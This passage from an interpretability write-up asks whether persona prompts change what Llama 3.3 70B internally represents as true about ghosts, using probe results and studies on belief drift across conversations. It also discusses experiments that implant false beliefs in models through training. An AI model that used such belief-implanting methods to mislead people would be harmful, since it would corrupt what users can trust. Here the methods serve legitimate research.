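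The false belief appeared after more than 3,000 training steps when the model reasoned before answering, and after 500 when it didn't. Heemskerk's personas gave their scores without reasoning first, so asking for reasoning might bring some of them closer to Llama's default answer about ghosts. However, the study of Qwen3-32B used only written answers, so it doesn't show whether the model's internal representation of the facts changed.

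### From settled facts to ghosts

Llama 3.3 70B could play Darwin without representing his mistakes as true. The ghost study used the same model and also gave it personas through prompts, so Llama probably played a medium without representing ghosts as real. If so, the medium's high stance score is evidence of what Llama associates with mediums, not of a change in what it represents as true.

The guess is uncertain because Sturgeon and colleagues left out questions like this one. Their instructions for writing the characters' false beliefs excluded religious, unfalsifiable and still debatable claims. The Victorian spiritualist is the persona closest to a medium, and its protection gap from in-context facts at layer 30 of Llama was one of the two smallest, at 0.26 compared with an average of 0.88. But the exclusions probably removed many of the beliefs that make someone a spiritualist, so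 the small gap is weak evidence about how the model represents claims about spirits.

A contested belief may also be easier to move than a settled one. Anthropic found that implanted facts contradicting basic knowledge about the world were brittle, and that the model represented them differently from genuine knowledge. Llama's training text surely contains many more sincere claims that ghosts exist than that light travels through an ether. A persona might therefore shift Llama's representation of ghosts by more than 0.05.

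A probe could test whether a persona changes what the model represents as true, but the scores would be hard to interpret. The ends of the scale come from statements with known answers, so a score of 0.5 for "Ghosts exist" could mean that the model represents the matter as unsettled or that the sentence sounds fairly plausible. The change in score between personas would be more informative than the score alone. If one persona is a medium, the test would also need other supernatural claims that a medium would reject, to separate belief in ghosts from a general tolerance for the supernatural.

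The length of the conversation could matter too. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers replayed two existing conversations to Google's Gemma, one of them about a model's consciousness, and measured how it represented various facts as each conversation progressed. Its representations of general facts stayed roughly the same, but those of claims related to the conversation could change dramatically. Sturgeon and colleagues scored short, isolated statements, which is close to how Heemskerk questioned the ghost personas. Their result is weaker evidence about a model that has spent twenty turns playing a medium and describing encounters with the dead.
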